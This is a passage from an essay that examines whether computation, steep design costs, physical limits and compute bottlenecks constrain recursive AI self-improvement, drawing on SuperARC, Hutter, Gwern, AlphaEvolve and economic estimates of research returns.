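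The best language model, ChatGPT-4.5, scored 0.042 by listing positions every time. Newer models, including ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5, scored zero because all their answers were wrong. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that models can get worse at basic algorithmic reasoning while their scores on other tests improve.

The newer models that scored zero probably attempted real formulas and failed, or interpreted the instructions differently. Copying a short sequence earns some credit, and several older and weaker models copied all 100 correctly, so ChatGPT-5.2 can very likely do it too. A few months later, Claude Fable 5 found the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, so its predecessors' zeros on this test were a poor predictor of how mathematical ability would develop.

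The top score is also questionable. The paper gives 1.000 to an ideal represented by AIXI and by the researchers' own method, which earns the score "by design". The test also uses this method to measure how simple an answer is. The method relies on the same counts of small programs' outputs that Zenil proposes to use against model collapse.

Even if one accepts SuperARC's ranking, it is evidence against the length ceiling. SuperARC gives the best scores to systems that find short formulas. Its top-ranked system looks up answers in a large table that a few lines of code could regenerate. So the system that the test rates most intelligent has a far shorter description than the file of any language model it beats.

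## How far computation replaces length as the limit on self-improvement

A few lines of code can regenerate the table behind SuperARC's top score, but only by running a vast number of small programs. Levin search and AIXItl have the same drawback, since they are short but take a long time to run.

On one reading, description length no longer limits self-improvement, and no other limit replaces it. A closed program that contains a way to test itself already has a long enough description for the best possible score, and no theorem sets a time by which it must stop improving. On another reading, computation time is now the limit. Each extra bit in a solver doubles the time Levin search may need to find it, and by the slow growth law a program can't make its successor deeper by more steps than it runs. If the search for a better program takes 10^275 years, improvement stops in practice even though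 no theorem requires it to.

Length doesn't stop a closed program from improving, but improvement takes computation. How much this limits the program depends on how steeply the required computation rises as it improves and whether it can reduce that requirement. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't help determine either.

### A limit that can move

A closed program's description length is fixed when it starts, apart from a few bits, but the amount of computation it can do can grow. Extra chips contain no information about any task, so a closed program that moves to a faster computer is still closed, and its Kolmogorov complexity doesn't change.

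Companies spend billions of dollars on computation, but large computing facilities are slow to build. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, the Colossus supercomputer took 122 days to complete, but one to two years is more typical. Meta's Hyperion, which will draw more than 1.5 gigawatts, will take four to five years.

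A program can also store the results of computation and reuse them, as AlphaZero does with its weights. If training takes 10^24 operations and the trained network then answers a trillion questions, training adds an average of only a trillion operations per answer.

Better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given result. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, an average factor of about 2.5 a year. No comparable gain is possible in length, because no method lets a closed program raise its own K by a factor of 700.

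More computation alone doesn't make a system better at improving itself. *From Grind to Grasp* calls it "recursive gain" when a system helps build a new version for which the next improvement of similar size takes less work, or for which the same resources produce a bigger improvement. A program that only moves to more chips has made no such gain. Its improvements may still come faster, even if each takes more work than the last.

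### Speed and intelligence

In *Can intelligence explode?*, Hutter (2012) separates an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence. Speed could explode if the engineers who design computers were programs. Suppose they need two years to design a computer twice as fast. On the new machine they do the same work in one year, then in six months, then in three, and so on. The intervals add up to four years, by which time the speed would be infinite.

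Speed makes an agent more capable when it gives the agent more time for the same problem, as when a chess program can run more searches before each move. But speed is not the same as intelligence. If a simulated society and its whole world speed up together, only people outside notice, because the members' clocks and problems speed up too.

Computation can grow outwards, as more matter becomes computers, or inwards, as the same matter computes more efficiently. If neither happens, better algorithms are the only remaining source of improvement, and Hutter thinks an explosion from that source alone is implausible. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, however, argues that software progress could plausibly keep accelerating on constant hardware, because better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs.

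In the very long run Hutter must be right, because a computer with fixed speed and memory can run only finitely many different programs before a deadline, and improvement ends with the best of them. But that limit could be far away. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that, once AI has fully automated AI research, efficiency could rise by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before it reaches its limits. The estimate comes from a simulation with assumed ranges for its parameters, so it is closer to an informed guess than a measurement. Even the low end of that range, a millionfold gain, would be dramatic.

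The infinite speed in Hutter's example also depends on design cycles that shrink towards zero. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless they do. If every cycle requires someone to build a chip or finish a training run, cycles can't become shorter than that work takes. But even if each cycle took a week, doubling the speed every cycle would multiply it by about 4.5 × 10^15 in a year.

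### What steep costs rule out

The technologist Ramez Naam has argued that intelligence won't grow explosively because designing a better mind gets disproportionately harder. If a mind twice as intelligent takes four times as much work to design, or exponentially more, each round of improvement will be smaller than the last. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, replies to this and similar arguments.

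Naam's assumption slows growth without imposing a ceiling. Suppose that reaching intelligence I takes a total of I² units of work, and that a program of intelligence I does I units a year. Each further unit of intelligence then takes about 2I units of work, so intelligence rises by half a unit a year indefinitely. If the total work grows exponentially with I, progress keeps slowing but never stops. An explosion requires the work needed to rise much less steeply. Gwern adds that Naam holds the amount of computation fixed, whereas a capable program could obtain more.

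Gwern's main objection is that complexity theory usually describes how hard it is to find exact answers in the worst case, as problems grow without limit. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a set of cities, is a standard hard problem. Yet researchers have found the exact answer for 85,900 cities, and a tour of 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. The theory also leaves out constant factors, which can differ between two programs by orders of magnitude.

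Small advantages can add up, too. By the Elo formula, a 2016 chess engine should score about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. Treating that as the chance of winning each game, Gwern calculates that the engine would win 99.8% of five-game matches.

A result from November 2026 supports Gwern's point about worst cases. The simplex method solves optimization problems by walking from corner to corner along the edges of a many-sided shape. OpenAI's disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture implies that for some shapes even the shortest walk is extremely long, so the textbook method can't be efficient on all of them. But Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, sees little practical relevance. The smallest such shape in the proof has 10^(10^19) dimensions, according to an AI model she consulted. Real software also makes small changes to the problem, and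 with suitable changes the method provably runs in polynomial time.

Theorists can also be wrong about which problems are hard. Much of complexity theory relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, must grow exponentially in the worst case. OpenAI's models disproved it in October 2026, as covered in Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026). The disproof doesn't make 3-SAT easy, since the time needed can grow more slowly than exponentially and still much faster than any polynomial.

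Gwern has shown that membership in a hard complexity class is weak evidence about practical limits, but this doesn't mean the limits are loose. Gwern's essay concludes that to know how far computation restricts an AI, we have to trace how computation affects its performance on actual tasks, and how that performance affects the world.

### How much computation physics allows

Physics sets limits on computation, but they are far above what any existing computer can do. Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules. In 2000 Seth Lloyd calculated that a kilogram of matter, with all its mass available as energy, could perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations per second.

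The table compares these limits with a supercomputer that performs 10^18 operations per second. The last two columns show how much larger a problem each computer could handle in the same time.

| Computer | Operations per second | Blind search: extra bits in the solver | Method whose cost grows as n²: increase in n |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gigawatt of current AI chips | about 10^21 | 10 | 30 times |
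| All sunlight reaching the Earth, at Landauer's limit | 6 × 10^37 | 66 | 8 billion times |
| The Sun's whole output, at Landauer's limit | 10^47 | 97 | 4 × 10^14 times |
| One kilogram at Lloyd's limit | 5 × 10^50 | 109 | 2 × 10^16 times |

The figures are only rough, because one arithmetic operation on a chip involves many bit erasures. Colder computers need less energy per erasure, and reversible ones could in principle avoid most erasures. But engineers may never get near these limits. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2023 that ordinary chip technology could become only about 200 times more energy-efficient.

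Lloyd's one-kilogram computer would extend a blind search by only 109 bits, or about 14 characters of text. With a method whose number of steps grows as the square of the problem's size, the same computer could handle problems 20 quadrillion times as large. If a closed program can find a better method, it therefore gains far more from that than from better hardware.

### What programs gain by finding faster methods

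AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, searches for better methods automatically. Language models rewrite a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. Google DeepMind reported these gains:

| Task | Gain |
|---|---|
| A matrix multiplication routine used in training Gemini | 23% faster |
| Training Gemini as a whole | 1% less time |
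| Assigning jobs to computers in Google's data centres | 0.7% of computing capacity recovered |
| Multiplying two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers | 48 multiplications instead of 49 |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, cite the 1% saving as an example of AI speeding up AI research. It also shows how the unimproved parts of a process limit the gain from improving one part. The routine became 23% faster but total training time fell by only 1%, so the routine had probably taken up about a twentieth of that time. Even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves some parts of the process and is then held back by the others. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can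 at most double its speed.

The saving of one multiplication in 49 grows with the size of the grids, because large grids can be treated as grids of smaller blocks. If the method is applied at every level, multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 grids takes about 12% fewer multiplications.

OpenAI's models have made a stronger kind of improvement, finding methods whose number of steps grows more slowly with the size of the problem. As of October 7, the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) includes a way to multiply n × n grids whose step count grows roughly as n^2.25, compared with n^2.81 for the 1969 method that AlphaEvolve improved on. Other gains in the collection are smaller. One paper solves the subset sum problem, which asks whether some of n given numbers add up to a target, in about 2^(0.49n) steps. The long-standing record was about 2^(0.5n), so for 100 numbers the saving is only a factor of two,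 ignoring constants.

On November 24 OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. Linear programming means choosing quantities, such as how much of each product to make, to get the best total within a set of limits. Huiberts explains that efficient methods have existed since Khachiyan's work on the ellipsoid method, but that they may need more arithmetic steps when the numbers in the problem have more digits. With a strongly polynomial algorithm, longer numbers make each step slower but don't add steps. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (Kalai, 2026) also lists a polynomial-time algorithm for a class of games that combine strategy and chance. The October collection had only a somewhat slower, quasi-polynomial method for these games.

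Some strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming must have a very short description. A program of a few kilobytes can go through all possible proofs in order and print the first algorithm that a proof shows to be strongly polynomial. Until November, nobody knew whether that program would ever print anything. It now certainly would, though hardly within the lifetime of the universe. The OpenAI model found such an algorithm in a practical amount of time, and no fact about the outside world was needed to derive it. (The model itself had learned from human mathematics, so this wasn't a closed system.)

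It's less clear how much computation these discoveries take. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the computing time behind the Hirsch disproof from the same batch, or how much its researchers steered the model (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*). A strongly polynomial algorithm can also be slower in practice than existing methods.

An experiment by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measured the cost of finding improvements. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small open-source language model. Human contributors' labour costs roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress had roughly levelled off by the low thousands of dollars per run. The agents' progress curve comes from a single run, and newer models may do better, but the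 result suggests that easy improvements can run out quickly, even when an automatic test is available.

### Whether research effort can replace computing power

If AI systems did all AI research, a company could run a great many of them at once. But they would need computing power to test their ideas. If thinking harder can't make up for the experiments they can't run, progress on fixed hardware will soon slow down.

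Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far research effort can replace computing power from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computation became much cheaper relative to salaries. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly a company shifts from one input to another when relative prices change. Research effort can largely replace computing power if the elasticity is above 1, but if it is below 1, a shortage of computing power eventually stops further effort from helping.

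| What researchers are assumed to need | Estimated elasticity |
|---|---|
| Computation in total | 2.58 |
| Experiments nearly as large as the biggest current models | −0.10 |

The two estimates have opposite implications. The model doesn't allow negative values, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra effort is useless without extra experiments. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find so quickly that a constant number of human researchers could also cause one, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

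The data are poor, with only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu assume that every company always used a third as much computation for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research and development computation for experiments and 10% for final training runs. An error in the ratio doesn't matter if it is the same every year. But a constant ratio also implies that the number of large experiments each company could run never changed, and the second estimate depends on that number. I would put little weight on either figure.

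Even a real bottleneck can leave room for a large speed-up. A standard formula combines computing power K and research effort L as

(½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where a negative ρ means that neither can fully replace the other. If K and L both start at 1 and L then grows without limit, the result approaches 2^(−1/ρ). With ρ = −0.2 this is 32, in line with the factor of about 30 in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*. Research would then speed up until a year's progress took less than two weeks, and go no faster. With ρ = −1, the limit is a factor of two.

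*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates the returns to research, r, where doubling research inputs multiplies software efficiency by 2^r. Progress can feed on itself only if r is above 1. The estimates based on counts of published papers are mostly above 1, with wide margins of error, while figures for OpenAI's staff and computing power give about 0.96. But these estimates assume that AI systems can take over all of the research input. If computing power accounts for two thirds of that input and stays fixed, r falls to a third of its value, which puts every central estimate below 1.

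Other bottlenecks don't involve chips. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that adding research teams may not multiply discoveries the way adding factories multiplies goods, because two teams may make the same discovery. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models tasks that only humans can do. Making AI more capable can reduce the number of these tasks, but making it more efficient doesn't. The paper deliberately leaves shortages of computation for training and experiments out of its model.

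### Algorithms that need scale

Some algorithms help only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that algorithmic progress multiplied training efficiency by about 2.5 a year at the largest scales but only 1.5 at small ones. Over seven years, those rates compound to factors of about 600 and 17.

Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training computation. If both are 10, capability is 100. Raising A alone to 1,000 leaves capability at 100, but also raising T to 20 brings it to 400. In this case, a program with fixed computing power would stop improving once A reached T, however much better its algorithms became.

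Companies may have found algorithms suited to large scales because they were building larger and larger models. Researchers with a fixed amount of computation would have reason to look for different algorithms, so we can't judge from past progress how much they would find.

### How close AI research is to sustaining its own acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues also calculate what it would take for AI progress to accelerate without any growth in human labour or training computation. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The condition is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

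1. The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so this is about 1.
2. The proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index. This is the least certain number.
3. The number of points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of e, or about 2.7. This is about 6.5.

One point must therefore raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. This is below the 15% threshold, and the staff probably overestimated the gain.

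This result depends on uncertain estimates. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold each year instead of threefold. If only that figure changes, the threshold drops to about 7% and the condition is met. On the other hand, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than the calculation assumes, the threshold is higher. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the benefit of each new point has probably been rising.

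Two METR researchers who co-wrote this work say in a note on it that an acceleration might fizzle out for lack of data, experiments or computation. They don't find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming, and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Questions that need experiments

More modelling won't settle these disagreements, because the models depend on quantities that nobody has measured well. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how many useful algorithms they find. Other experiments could test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones, and how much of the apparent progress in algorithms comes from better data. Only a few companies can afford to run such tests at the largest scale.

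Cunningham and colleagues propose cheaper options, such as varying the AI labour on a project instead of the human labour. Companies could also ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power or both. They already have some of the missing numbers, but publish almost nothing about how much they spend running AI models for their own research.

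A closed program that contains a dataset could run some of these experiments itself, since training a small model with a new method is a computation. Arbitrary facts still have to come from outside the program. Cunningham and colleagues think AI may accelerate first in areas where it can check its own work, such as software and mathematics. Even a program that learned to train its successors a thousand times faster could have to wait years for the results of a clinical trial.
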